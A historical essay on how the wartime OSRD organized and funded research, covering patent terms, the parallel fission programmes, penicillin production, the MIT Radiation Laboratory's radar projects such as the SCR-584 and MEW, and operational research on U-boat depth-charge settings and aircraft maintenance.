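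The OSRD's standard clause required the contractor to study a given problem and deliver a final report by a fixed date. It stated the objective in general terms and left the method to the contractor. A laboratory could fail and still be paid, but short contracts discouraged waste. They often ran for six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work was going well, so a laboratory that produced nothing could expect to lose its next contract. The OSRD had also chosen people with reputations to protect, and many of them had friends or relatives in uniform.

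Work usually started before the contract existed. The OSRD could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, which let the researchers begin while the lawyers settled the terms. According to Stewart, the parties often signed the contract weeks or months later. MIT's radar laboratory started research on 10 November 1940, several months before the university had a final contract.

The OSRD also paid overhead, the cost of buildings, heating, administration and other things that a laboratory needs but cannot charge to one project. Federal agencies had not done this before for outside research. The rate was 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms (Gross and Sampat 2021, *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*). Gross and Sampat think these generous terms helped persuade institutions to lend their best people. MIT kept the 50 per cent rate on its smaller contracts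 but agreed to ceilings on the overhead it could claim, and the OSRD settled the final sums with its large contractors only at the end of the war.

Owens views the arrangement less favourably. He argues that having Washington manage research and private contractors carry it out let Bush mobilize quickly, but also led to an uncontrolled spread of such deals, which defeated Bush's hopes for civilian oversight after the war. Even if Owens is right, most of this harm came after 1945, and speed mattered more than tidy oversight during the war.

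### Who owned the inventions

The patent clause caused more trouble. The NDRC's first version let the government decide whether to patent anything invented under a contract, and who would own the patent. Kilgore and others later defended the principle behind it, that the public should own what it paid for. Several large firms refused to sign. They were lending their best staff at cost, often to work on problems close to their own business. A company that had spent years on a technology might adapt it slightly under a contract, lose the right to use the adaptation, and then see the government license it to a competitor.

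After long negotiations the NDRC wrote a second version, known as the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention. The government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention for defence, although the NDRC had wanted a licence for all government purposes. Contractors had to report every invention, and if they chose not to patent one, the government could.

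The NDRC kept the original clause, the "short form", for medical research and for laboratories where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff. These laboratories included those working on radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. Together the three universities received about 46 per cent of all OSRD contract money, so the government kept the rights to a large part of what it paid for. Fission contracts began under the long form. Once a bomb looked possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure the rights for the government, and every contractor agreed to switch to the short form.

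In the patent clause, the NDRC gave up some public rights to get private firms to start work. If it had insisted on owning all patent rights, it would have lost companies that could both invent a device and build it. Disputes over individual patents continued anyway, and Owens suggests that the most serious was with Raytheon, a Massachusetts electronics firm.

### Where the money went

The budget grew more than sixfold in the OSRD's second year and more than threefold in its third.

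| Fiscal year | OSRD spending |
|---|---|
| 1940–41 | $6.2 million |
| 1941–42 | $39.6 million |
| 1942–43 | $142.5 million |
| 1943–46 (three years) | about $348 million |
| Total | about $536 million |

Of the 2,500 or so contracts that Gross and Sampat count, about 1,500 came from the NDRC, 570 from the medical committee and roughly 100 from the fission programme. Despite the large number of contracts, the money was concentrated in a few institutions. MIT received $106.8 million, or 23 per cent of the total, and spent 94 per cent of its share on radar. Caltech received $76.6 million, nearly all for rockets. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 per cent of the total, while the ten largest firms received only 12.5 per cent. Ten states received about nine-tenths of the money.

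Bush and his colleagues had expected complaints about the concentration of research and accepted them. A new laboratory in a state without physicists would have needed buildings and staff before it could produce anything. The risk of concentration was that a few groups would decide which ideas to pursue. The OSRD reduced this risk by letting rival groups work on the same problem when nobody knew which approach would succeed.

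These sums are also small next to what the armed services spent on finished equipment. By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, over five times the cost of all OSRD research.

### Five routes to a bomb

Physicists knew by 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy, and that this might set off a chain reaction. The isotope that splits most readily, uranium-235, makes up only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically the same and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, which makes them very hard to separate.

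When the NDRC began, it took over a small government committee on uranium led by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Bush added five scientists to the committee and removed its Army and Navy members, since the NDRC now dealt with the services. He also kept foreign-born scientists off it, in deference to the Army and Navy. The Department of Energy notes that these scientists had formed the core of the original group, so the committee lost expertise.

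The NDRC's leaders disagreed over whether to fund fission research at all, since the war might end before it produced anything useful. They asked physicists who were not deeply involved in the work to judge it. These reviewers recommended a much stronger effort but thought useful results would probably take years. Briggs then asked for three times as much money, although the programme still cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. British research also made a bomb look more feasible. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that the evidence came only from laboratories and that separating uranium on a large scale might fail, but Roosevelt told him to go ahead.

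By May 1942 researchers had five ways to get material for a bomb. Three of them separated uranium-235:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly faster.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.
- The electromagnetic method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply.

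The other two made plutonium instead of separating isotopes. Plutonium also splits readily, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from uranium. Both methods used a pile, or reactor, in which a material slows the neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. One used graphite as this material and the other used heavy water.

Each method might fail for its own reasons. Briggs and the leaders of the research groups proposed building pilot plants for all five before any had been shown to work. Bush and Conant sent the plan to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army build the plants.

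If each of the five methods had a 40 per cent chance of working, took a year to test, and succeeded or failed independently of the others, the chance of all five failing would be 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. Trying them together would therefore give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success within a year, compared with 40 per cent for one method alone. Trying them one after another would give the same 92 per cent chance but could take five years. The real methods were not fully independent, because both piles depended on a chain reaction that nobody had yet produced, so running all five projects was somewhat less safe than this calculation suggests.

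On 2 December 1942 the Chicago group, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, produced the first controlled chain reaction in a graphite pile. This proved the principle but left the question of production open, because the pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. By the spring of 1943 the OSRD had given up on the centrifuge, and it dropped heavy water soon afterwards.

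On 1 May 1943 the OSRD transferred its fission contracts to the Army's Manhattan Project. Owens dates the transfer to the end of 1942, probably because it was gradual, with the Army already building plants while OSRD scientists continued their research. The Army continued with the remaining three methods, all of which supplied material for the bombs of 1945.

Gross and Sampat put the OSRD's fission research at $19 million, spread over nearly 50 contractors. The Department of Energy gives about $15 million, including the NDRC's early spending, compared with $2.2 billion under the Army. On either count, research cost less than 1 per cent of the total. Pursuing five methods was cheap while they were laboratory projects but would have been very expensive once they needed factories. The OSRD's choice to fund all five and then stop two therefore looks sensible. The United States then built plants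 for the other three at once, an expense that few other wartime problems justified.

### Natural and synthetic penicillin

Penicillin posed a different problem because scientists already knew that it worked. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and a decade later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford purified the active substance. The laboratory could not make enough for proper trials, and British drug firms were too strained by the war to help. In 1941 Florey went to the United States to find help with production. He approached a Department of Agriculture laboratory that had experience in growing moulds and A. N. Richards, the chairman of the OSRD's medical committee, who promised to do everything possible to speed production.

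The committee backed two approaches. One was for firms to grow the mould in bulk and extract the drug, which required better yields and large factories. The other was for chemists to work out the structure of the molecule and make it from simpler chemicals, which promised unlimited supplies if they succeeded. The committee signed contracts for synthesis with nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Several of these contracts provided no money, because the firms were already doing the research. These were meant to let the firms share results and to settle the patent rights.

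The committee's work on natural penicillin was more persuasion than research. Beginning in late 1941, it brought reluctant drug firms, among them Merck, Squibb and Pfizer, together with the government mould experts, and it arranged waivers so that their cooperation would not break antitrust law. The firms paid for their own work and gave the committee penicillin for trials, at first free and later at cost. Doctors received it if they agreed to send back detailed case reports, and the reviewers eventually had reports on more than 10,000 patients.

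Treating one patient took about a million units of penicillin. In 1942 the firms made about 40 million units a month, enough for 40 people. In June 1944 they made 117.5 billion, enough for more than 100,000, and a year later nearly 650 billion. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. The OSRD was only partly responsible for this growth. The War Production Board, which controlled scarce industrial materials, recruited some 20 firms to build large plants and helped them with equipment and expertise.

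The effort to synthesize penicillin failed, although some chemists had promised results within months. The molecule was harder to make than they expected, the British and American groups did not share enough information, and researchers had trouble getting penicillin to study. The OSRD closed the programme once factories could produce enough penicillin. Its findings helped chemists in the 1950s alter natural penicillin to make new drugs.

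The failed effort to synthesize penicillin may also have slowed production by fermentation. Firms feared that a cheap synthetic drug might soon make a fermentation plant worthless, and this reportedly held back investment. The government had paid for the uranium plants and carried the risk that one method would overtake another, but private firms bore much of that risk with penicillin. Backing rival approaches works best when the people building one do not lose money if another succeeds.

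The search for a malaria drug was broader still. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all American supplies of quinine, the standard treatment. The OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best drug they produced, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. The most useful research for the front was the testing of atabrine, the drug soldiers took, which German chemists had developed before the war. Its unpleasant side effects had put off soldiers and commanders until the researchers showed in 1943 that it was safe and effective. General Douglas MacArthur then ordered his troops to take it, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944.

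### Friction, and who told the story

The OSRD relied on officers to tell its scientists what the services needed. Each division had Army and Navy liaison officers, who arranged field trials and eased the move from laboratory to factory. But the services kept reassigning them, and their replacements had to learn the work from the beginning. The OSRD partly solved this by keeping contacts at several levels, so that one transfer did not cut off communication. Bush himself chaired the committee that advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff on new weapons.

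Relations with the Army were generally good, but the Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a competitor. It had reason to, since it had detected aircraft by radar in 1936 without Bush's help, and the NDRC was now recruiting physicists from across the country. Bush had promised to supplement the services' work, not replace it. When the laboratory resisted, he lobbied other Navy offices until he got his way. He also had to fight the Public Health Service for control of medical research, a field he had been reluctant to enter because he thought doctors feuded more than most people.

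The divisions also competed with each other. Gun-aiming radar belonged to both the radar and the fire-control divisions, which argued over who should develop it. They settled one dispute by running a joint project, and Bush settled another by decree. Secrecy rules made matters worse by allowing one division to tell another only what the other's work strictly required. Bush's direct access to Roosevelt and nearly unlimited money made these problems easier to overcome, though he and his colleagues did not remove them.

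Much of this account comes from people who took part. Stewart and Conant helped run the OSRD, and Bush's memoir defends his own decisions. Gross and Sampat warn that some of these authors were also arguing about how the government should fund science after the war, which gave them a motive to make the OSRD look good. Historians can check their dates, sums and contract terms against the agency's files, but they can't as easily check the claim that independence from the services made the OSRD successful, because no comparable agency worked under military control at the same time.

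Owens went through the often routine letters in the contract files kept by Stewart's office. Unlike the leaders' memoirs, they gave him the impression that engineering had often mattered more than science, and that the most important skill was the ability to move comfortably between universities, firms, government offices and the armed services.

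## The MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940–1944

The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, or Rad Lab, was the largest laboratory that the OSRD paid for, and its history can be used to trace and date a device's progress through every stage of the innovation cycle. Its founders borrowed the name from Ernest Lawrence's nuclear physics laboratory at Berkeley so that outsiders would not guess it worked on radar. It opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists in 10,000 square feet of MIT's main buildings. Lawrence used his contacts to recruit them, and most were physicists who had worked on particle accelerators. They knew how to handle high-frequency currents, but hardly any had built a radar set. Their director, Lee DuBridge, came from the University of Rochester.

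The staff passed 1,000 by the end of 1942 and peaked at 3,897 in August 1945, when the laboratory occupied forty times its original space. About 1,200 of them were scientists and engineers, and the rest included technicians, mechanics, draughtsmen and clerks. Women made up 36 per cent of the workforce, partly because the laboratory trained them for technical jobs as the draft took men away.

In the autumn of 1940, the British visitors and the NDRC's Microwave Committee agreed on three projects. The most urgent was a 10 cm radar that a night fighter could carry to find bombers in the dark. The other two were a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system.

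### One antenna instead of two

The group first had to find out whether it could build a working radar around the British magnetron, and it set itself a deadline of 6 January 1941. On 4 January it tested a set on the roof of an MIT building and within minutes picked up echoes from the Boston skyline across the Charles River.

This set used one antenna to send pulses and another, at the far end of the roof behind a wire screen, to receive echoes, but an aircraft has room for only one. Sharing an antenna is difficult because the transmitter sends out kilowatts, while the echo from another aircraft a few miles away is less than a billionth of a watt. The receiver's first stage was a crystal detector, which would burn out if even a small part of the outgoing pulse leaked through.

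The set therefore needed a transmit-receive switch, which blocks the path to the receiver during each pulse and reopens it almost at once. The switch must recover quickly because a night fighter's crew needs the radar until they are near enough to see the bomber. If recovery takes ten millionths of a second, the radar misses every echo from closer than about 1,600 yards.

Jim Lawson, one of the few staff members with a strong background in amateur radio, took on the problem. His team put a klystron, a microwave tube too weak to serve as a transmitter, in front of the crystal as a buffer. On 10 January the set worked with a single antenna, and DuBridge telegraphed Washington that they had "succeeded with one eye".

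On 10 March, four months after the laboratory opened, an experimental radar set flew in a B-18 bomber with a nose of Plexiglas, which microwaves pass through. On a later flight that month, the set detected aircraft and ships. The crew then flew to the Navy's submarine base in Connecticut, where the set detected surfaced submarines from three miles away. The laboratory's three original projects had not included submarine search.

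### A radar that followed its target

The US Army's anti-aircraft radar in 1941, the SCR-268, used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres and was too inaccurate to aim guns. Crews used it to point searchlights and then followed the aircraft by eye. British and Canadian engineers were planning a microwave set that relied on human operators to follow the target. The Rad Lab group under Louis Ridenour, which included Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport, wanted the radar to lock onto an aircraft and follow it automatically.

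The beam of the set they eventually produced was about four degrees wide, which at 10,000 yards covers about 700 yards of sky. Conical scanning let them measure direction far more finely than that. The beam pointed slightly to one side of the antenna's axis and spun around it in a narrow cone. An aircraft exactly on the axis returned a steady echo. If the aircraft was slightly above the axis, the echo grew stronger each time the beam passed the top of its circle and weaker at the bottom. The timing of the rise showed the direction of the error, and its size showed how large the error was. Electric motors then turned the antenna until the variation disappeared, and kept correcting it as the aircraft moved.

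The finished set could measure direction to about 0.06 degrees, or ten yards at a range of 10,000 yards. Alfred Loomis, the chairman of the Microwave Committee, had proposed conical scanning in October 1940, but Germany's Würzburg radar also used it in 1941, so the idea was not uniquely American. The American advance was using the echo to control the motors that aimed the antenna.

The guns also needed a predictor, a machine that calculates where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Bell Laboratories was developing an electronic one, later called the M9, that could take the radar's readings directly and control four guns. A predictor works out the aircraft's speed from successive positions and projects its path forward, so the miss caused by a small error in speed grows with the shell's time of flight. If the flight lasts 20 seconds, an error of five yards a second puts the shell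 100 yards off. An operator who follows a target by hand moves in small jerks, and each jerk registers in the predictor as a change in the aircraft's speed. Automatic tracking removed many of these jerks.

To test the idea, Getting and Davenport borrowed a power-driven gun turret that General Electric had designed for the B-29 bomber and replaced its guns with a camera. Boston had too little air traffic to provide targets, so Dave Griggs, a Harvard geologist, flew his own light plane around Cambridge. On 31 May 1941 the radar tracked his plane automatically.

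### From a truck to Anzio

In June DuBridge approved buying a truck to carry the equipment. The group called it XT-1, for "experimental truck", and meant it for further research. By September it had an antenna four feet across, and in late November it went to Fort Hancock, New Jersey, for its first service trials. In an oral history excerpted in the Greenwich Sentinel, Davenport recalled that he drove it there himself with an armed guard beside him, and that the test took place on 7 December 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

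The attack interrupted the trials, which resumed in February 1942 at Fort Monroe, Virginia, with the Bell predictor attached. In more than sixty tracking runs, the probable error (the margin within which half of the measurements fall) was less than 0.06 degrees in angle and about 20 yards in range. Guns using the system shot down towed targets with as few as eight rounds. This best result, against targets that did not dodge, is a poor guide to the number of shells needed in battle. The Army's Coast Artillery Board judged XT-1 better for the purpose than any other radar it had tested. On 2 April the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 sets and named the production version the SCR-584.

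The NDRC's leaders were already considering how Germany might respond. In *SCR-584 Jamming*, the physicist Winfield Salisbury recalls that while the group was still testing the experimental set on an island in Boston Harbor, Bush and Loomis asked him to find out how easily an enemy could jam it. They wanted to be ready to change the design if jamming succeeded. Starting such work before the enemy has a countermeasure can shorten the time a side takes to recover from one.

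Accounts differ over how much the design changed before production. Davenport remembered the Army telling the manufacturers, "Don't change a thing." According to InfoAge, a museum on the site of the Army's old Camp Evans radar laboratory in New Jersey, that laboratory redesigned XT-1 to meet military specifications. The museum's account is probably closer to the truth, since at least the antenna changed, from four feet across to six. Davenport's memory for figures was also unreliable. He said that General Electric and Westinghouse each had orders for 1,700 sets, but the total usually given for all production is just under 1,700.

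The first factory set arrived in May 1943, but Army field units did not receive the radar until early 1944. InfoAge and FortWiki's *SCR 584* both date its first combat use to February 1944, on the Anzio beachhead in Italy, where it helped break up German air attacks. Some accounts also place it at Salerno in September 1943, but that is hard to reconcile with the early 1944 deliveries, so February 1944 is the safer date.

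| Stage of the SCR-584 | Began | Ended | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, to first automatic tracking | November 1940 | 31 May 1941 | 7 |
| Building the truck | 31 May 1941 | Late November 1941 | 6 |
| Service trials, to the Army's order | Late November 1941 | 2 April 1942 | 4 |
| Redesign and tooling, to the first factory set | 2 April 1942 | May 1943 | 13 |
| Getting sets to the front, to first combat use | May 1943 | February 1944 | 9 |
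| Total | November 1940 | February 1944 | 39 |

The period after the order lasted 22 months, longer than all the research, building and testing before it. If Ridenour's group had achieved automatic tracking in half the time, the radar would have been ready for combat only three or four months sooner, cutting the total time by less than a tenth. The last nine months are the hardest to justify. Accounts of the set attribute them to bureaucratic problems but give little detail. The Navy had a version of the same radar, also built by General Electric, working on two aircraft carriers by October 1943, which suggests that the Army's delay was not mainly technical.

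The laboratory's navigation project moved faster. In Loran, short for "long-range navigation", pairs of ground stations send out synchronized pulses, and a receiver on a ship or aircraft measures the time between their arrivals. If the pulses arrive a thousandth of a second apart, the ship is about 186 miles closer to one station than to the other, which places it on a known curve. A second pair of stations gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross. The group began work in January 1941, and its first stations opened for regular service 21 months later, on 1 October 1942. Loran could start with four stations, which the laboratory's own engineers helped to install, whereas the Army needed more than a thousand gun-laying radars.

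Crews kept finding new uses for the SCR-584. The set weighed ten tons, and according to FortWiki, thirteen men could install it in two hours, with another four hours needed for accurate alignment. In Normandy, one anti-aircraft battalion lent its guns to the field artillery and left its radar further back. Tactical Notebook's *Repurposing Radar* describes how the operators there began trying to locate German artillery with it. Other crews guided fighter-bombers to targets that the pilots could not see, and neither use required a new device.

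### Reorganizing after Pearl Harbor

Until December 1941 DuBridge half expected the laboratory to close in 1942. After Pearl Harbor he sold his house in Rochester and moved to Boston for good. The laboratory would now have to engineer its sets for the field, build some of them, install them, train their crews and help maintain them. DuBridge estimated that this would take 3,000 people, about six times as many as he had.

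The laboratory had organized itself around the parts of a radar set. Separate sections handled pulse generators, transmitter tubes, antennas, receivers, display tubes, klystrons and theory, and an eighth put the pieces together. Recruits picked their own sections in the first weeks. Dividing the work by component suited research, because an improved receiver could go into every set the laboratory made, but nobody had the job of delivering a finished radar to a particular user.

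Edward Bowen, the British radar scientist who had brought the magnetron to America and stayed at MIT, proposed three independent units for ground, shipboard and airborne radar, each making its own components. He drew on the experience of the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Britain's main radar laboratory. The component researchers objected that they would lose touch with the range of practical problems that led to their best ideas.

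In March 1942 DuBridge adopted a compromise, with one set of divisions for component groups and another for groups working on complete systems. There were separate systems divisions for airborne radar, ground and ship radar, gunfire control and special systems. The divisions had considerable autonomy but needed each other's work. The two kinds of groups had different priorities, which caused friction, but the arrangement kept component experts in contact with people who knew how the components failed in use. DuBridge and his senior staff chose the strongest leaders first and then set the boundaries of the divisions to suit them. A steering committee of division heads set priorities every week and left the methods to the groups.

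Manufacturers objected to the expansion. Bell Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry had representatives on the Microwave Committee, some of whom argued that the laboratory was encroaching on industry's work and was not suited to engineering. Loomis believed that the scientists had to stay involved with a device until it was in use. The committee sided with him and recommended a severalfold increase in staff.

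The firms were partly right about engineering. The laboratory found that a factory could copy a prototype exactly and still produce a set that performed badly, so many designs needed extensive rework. It also had to teach microwave methods to companies that had never used them. A maker of car locks became the services' source of parts for waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves inside a set, and a car manufacturer built precision antenna mounts. But the firms also had a commercial reason to object, because the laboratory's contract gave the government ownership of inventions made there.

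Industry remained involved as the laboratory expanded. Firms built most of the sets that the laboratory designed, and those sets made up 48 per cent, by value, of the radar the United States bought during the war. Other laboratories and companies designed the rest. DuBridge (1946), in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, described the wartime work as a joint effort with British laboratories, Army and Navy laboratories and many American firms. His claim that each Allied set was far in advance of anything the enemy had is too sweeping, because Germany had gun-laying radar with conical scanning in 1941.

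*Radar in World War II*, the main account of these disputes, is by Guerlac, whom the laboratory employed as its historian. His position gave him access to people and records, but it also means that readers learn the industrial side of the argument mostly from its opponents.

### Building sets by hand

The services relied on crash production for small numbers of new sets because they had no other good way to get them quickly. Their research groups considered a job finished once they had demonstrated a device, and their purchasing offices disliked buying anything not yet standardized for mass production. Factories took months to deliver.

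In September 1941 the NDRC authorized a model shop for the laboratory. Research Corporation, a private foundation with a portfolio of patents, set up a subsidiary, Research Construction Company, to run it. Research Corporation's *Research Corp, MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012) reports that the shop occupied 20,000 square feet down the street from the laboratory. Under a memorandum of January 1942, the shop would make models for the services to test or the laboratory to develop further, and a larger manufacturer would take over any device that proved useful. The shop worked on a "no-profit and no-loss" basis and produced $12 million worth of experimental radar equipment before it closed in January 1946. Bush and the MIT president Karl Compton both sat on Research Corporation's board, a conflict of interest that would have been more serious if the shop had made a profit.

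Emergency orders soon replaced ordinary model-making. On 17 December 1941 the Signal Corps ordered fifty sets of the SCR-582, a microwave radar for watching coasts and harbours. Five went ashore with the invasion of North Africa in November 1942, the first microwave ground radars to see combat. That was eleven months after the order, half the time the SCR-584 took. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of crash production, since the SCR-582 did not need automatic tracking or a predictor and the Army wanted far fewer sets.

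Between 1943 and 1945 the NDRC's radar division delivered more than $30 million worth of equipment to the Army and Navy through crash production. That was 22 per cent of the division's budget but only about 1 per cent of what the country spent on radar. Production on this scale could not equip an army, but it could give a few units a new device before the enemy had a countermeasure.

### Microwave Early Warning

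The best example of crash production is Microwave Early Warning (MEW), a radar for detecting aircraft at long range. The physicist Luis Alvarez conceived it in the months after Pearl Harbor, when a Japanese air attack on the West Coast seemed possible. Existing long-range sets used waves of a metre or more, so their beams were wide and missed low-flying aircraft. Alvarez wanted the same range with a narrow beam.

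Alvarez used an antenna 25 feet wide, which gave a beam of only 0.8 degrees at a wavelength of 10 cm. A row of 106 small aerials, called dipoles, fed the reflector. Early versions also sent out strong stray beams to the sides, so an aircraft several degrees away could appear to be straight ahead. In May 1942 he halved the spacing by adding a second set of dipoles in the gaps between the first. The wave travelling down the feed reached each new dipole half a cycle out of step with its neighbours, so he turned alternate dipoles round to reverse their output and bring them all back into step. The stray beams shrank, and the finished radar could detect aircraft at about 190 miles.

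General Electric received an order for 100 sets in the summer of 1943 but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory agreed to build five by hand, and these were the only ones available for operations during the war. The first reached Start Point, on the Devon coast, in January 1944. On 20 March, before its communications were ready, trainee operators noticed a formation 170 miles out over the Atlantic and telephoned a nearby control station, which could not detect it. The formation was fourteen American B-17 bombers carrying 140 men, lost and preparing to come down in the sea, and the controllers guided them home.

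A radar set that arrived in January 1944 could serve for 16 months before Germany surrendered, compared with three months for one that arrived in February 1945. The earlier set was also available for the invasion of France. On D-Day the Devon radar directed fighter patrols and helped rescuers find pilots in the Channel. American airmen rebuilt another set to travel in 17 vehicles, and it landed on Omaha Beach six days later.

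The laboratory shipped these hand-built sets before it had tested them thoroughly, so their builders often had to go with them, and from September 1943 it kept a branch in England partly for this purpose. Sending scientists to airfields left fewer to work in Cambridge.

### Selling radar to the services

DuBridge later wrote that the laboratory's staff followed the war and tried to work out what the forces would need next, without waiting for official requests. Persuading the services often took strenuous "selling". Demonstrations worked best. In 1941 the laboratory put an experimental set on the destroyer USS Semmes, with a display that drew echoes as a map centred on the ship. The crew used it to lead three submarines into harbour through heavy fog, finding buoys that the lookouts could not see. The Navy ordered a production version, the SG, from Raytheon, and it became one of the most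 widely used shipboard radars of the war.

Work on one device sometimes led to another. In August 1941 Alvarez, himself a pilot, watched the gun-laying radar follow an aircraft and realized that a controller with such a set could talk a pilot down to a runway in bad weather. His first trials failed because the radar also picked up the aircraft's reflection from the ground, which could make the aircraft appear to be below the runway. He and Loomis solved this with narrower 3 cm beams, one scanning up and down and the other from side to side. The laboratory tested the system in England in 1943, and commanders in every theatre then asked for it.

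Visiting officers made it easier for the laboratory to sell its work to the military. The Army and Navy kept permanent offices there, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited every day. In April 1942 Edward Bowles, an MIT engineer and the Microwave Committee's first secretary, became the secretary of war's consultant on radar, which gave the laboratory an ally near the top of the War Department.

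Support from headquarters did not ensure that commanders in the field would use a new radar. General Hap Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, sent the fourth MEW set to Saipan, an island base for bombers attacking Japan, although it was urgently wanted in Europe. The local air commander preferred to save it for Iwo Jima, and the Navy, which had the final say in the area, thought the existing defences were adequate. The set stayed in its crates for months. On 27 November 1944 Japanese aircraft flew in below the coverage of the island's other radars, and the attacks destroyed eleven B-29 bombers and killed 45 Americans. Admiral Nimitz gave the set top priority on 3 December, but it did not become fully operational until 3 January 1945, after the last Japanese bomb had fallen on the island. The laboratory had shortened production by a year, but divided command lost part of the time saved.

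### Late projects and the night-fighter set

The laboratory could also start a project too late. Shipboard radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, and Japanese pilots approached American fleets at low altitude. In June 1942 a joint Army-Navy committee recommended that the Navy put a search radar in an aircraft and relay its picture to a ship. Other work took priority, and the Navy did not formally ask for the system until February 1944. The laboratory delivered the first production set thirteen months later, which was fast for equipment that required a rebuilt torpedo bomber, a one-megawatt radar and a television link. At its peak the project, called Cadillac, took about a fifth of the technical staff's time. The system reached the fleet too late to affect the war.

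The laboratory had recurring trouble keeping staff. Microwave radar depended on young men trained in techniques that older physicists often did not know, and draft officials wanted these same men. In the spring of 1944 the Massachusetts draft director demanded fifty of them. Compton protested to the War Department that morale had reached "an all-time low" and that his best people worried about the draft more than anything else. The laboratory was able to keep the men only after Bush and the OSRD intervened.

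The laboratory gave up its first priority, a radar set for night fighters, within a year. By the summer of 1941 the Luftwaffe had moved most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union, and British cities no longer faced raids every night. Meanwhile, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Allied yards could replace them. In July Denis Robinson came from TRE to ask the laboratory to work on finding submarines instead, and DuBridge began to wind down the night-fighter set. American night fighters received a microwave radar, the SCR-720, in 1944. The laboratory and Bell Laboratories designed it, and the RAF also adopted it.

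Much of the work on the original set still had value after the set was given up, because the magnetron, the transmit-receive switch and the experience of fitting a 10 cm radar into an aircraft were as useful for finding submarines as for finding bombers. By the autumn of 1941 the laboratory had at least five submarine-search projects, each for a different type of aircraft.

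## Operational research and radar against U-boats, 1941–1944

When the MIT laboratory turned to submarine search in the summer of 1941, RAF Coastal Command, which patrolled the sea lanes, already had Blackett and a section of scientists studying how to use its existing aircraft more effectively. The section included the physicist E. J. Williams, not to be confused with E. C. Williams, who had worked on radar plots and fighter losses for Fighter Command.

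German submarines, or U-boats, ran slowly on electric motors underwater because their diesel engines needed air. They had to surface often to recharge their batteries, which gave Allied aircraft a regular chance to attack. An aircraft could sink a surfaced U-boat if it arrived before the lookouts saw it and the U-boat dived.

### Setting the depth charge

At the start of the war, aircrews set their depth charges to explode at 100 or 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners had worked out how long a U-boat would have to dive between sighting the aircraft and the explosion, and chose the depth the boat could reach in that time.

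The scientists at Coastal Command objected that a U-boat with time to go deep also had time to move. At six knots it would cover about 300 feet in 30 seconds, in a direction the aircrew could not see. According to HistoryNet, a charge could sink a U-boat only within about 20 feet, so even a charge set to the right depth would almost always explode too far away. When the U-boat was still on the surface or had just left it, the aircrew knew where it was, but their charges exploded too far below it. Williams proposed giving up on the deep U-boats and setting the charges for the shallow ones. The command changed the setting first to about 33 feet and then to 25.

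The blog post *operations research* (2019) gives success rates for attacks on submerged U-boats. With the 100-foot setting, crews sank 1 per cent and damaged 14 per cent. With the 25-foot setting, they sank 7 per cent and damaged 11 per cent. The share of U-boats hit rose only from 15 to 18 per cent, so most of the gain came from sinking U-boats that crews would previously only have damaged.

Estimates of the gain vary widely. The blog's figures imply a sevenfold rise in sinkings, but only among U-boats that had already dived. HistoryNet claims a fivefold rise for American crews, whose depth charges had been set to 75 feet. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) reports a twofold improvement. Morse and Kimball ran the US Navy's operational research and had its records, so their figure is the safest.

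Even a factor of two may overstate the effect of the new setting, because weapons and tactics were also changing. The historian Colin Baxter credits a new depth charge filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, with finally giving Coastal Command an effective weapon. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, adds that crews stopped aiming ahead of the submarine and spaced their charges further apart. Nobody ran a trial to separate these effects. The case for the shallow setting rests partly on convincing geometry and partly on how little new equipment it required.

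Surprise also mattered, since a crew that caught a U-boat on the surface had the best chance of sinking it. Most of the aircraft had come from Bomber Command and were still black for night flying. After an analyst asked what colour they were, the section had other colours tested, and Coastal Command eventually painted its aircraft white.

### Flying and maintenance

McCue estimates that an hour of patrol took about 33 man-hours, including maintenance. A station with 33,000 man-hours a month could therefore support 1,000 hours of flying, and more aircraft would not increase this without more mechanics.

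Coastal Command had been judging its squadrons partly by the share of their aircraft that were ready to fly. Cecil Gordon, a geneticist in the section, argued that this discouraged flying, because aircraft were more likely to stay ready if they didn't fly. Suppose a squadron has 12 aircraft, each needs two days of repair after a day's flying, and the mechanics can work on six at once. If the commander insists on having nine ready, only three can be under repair, so the squadron can fly an average of at most one and a half aircraft a day. If he drops the rule, six can be under repair and three can fly every day. The squadron then flies twice as much, although the share of its aircraft ready to fly falls from three-quarters to a half.

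Gordon's scheme, called planned flying and maintenance, set each month's flying according to how much work the mechanics could do. Morse and Kimball describe a similar problem at an American field kitchen, where soldiers queued to clean their mess kits in two tubs for washing and two for rinsing. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so an analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. The change raised the line's capacity by 50 percent, and on most days the queue disappeared.

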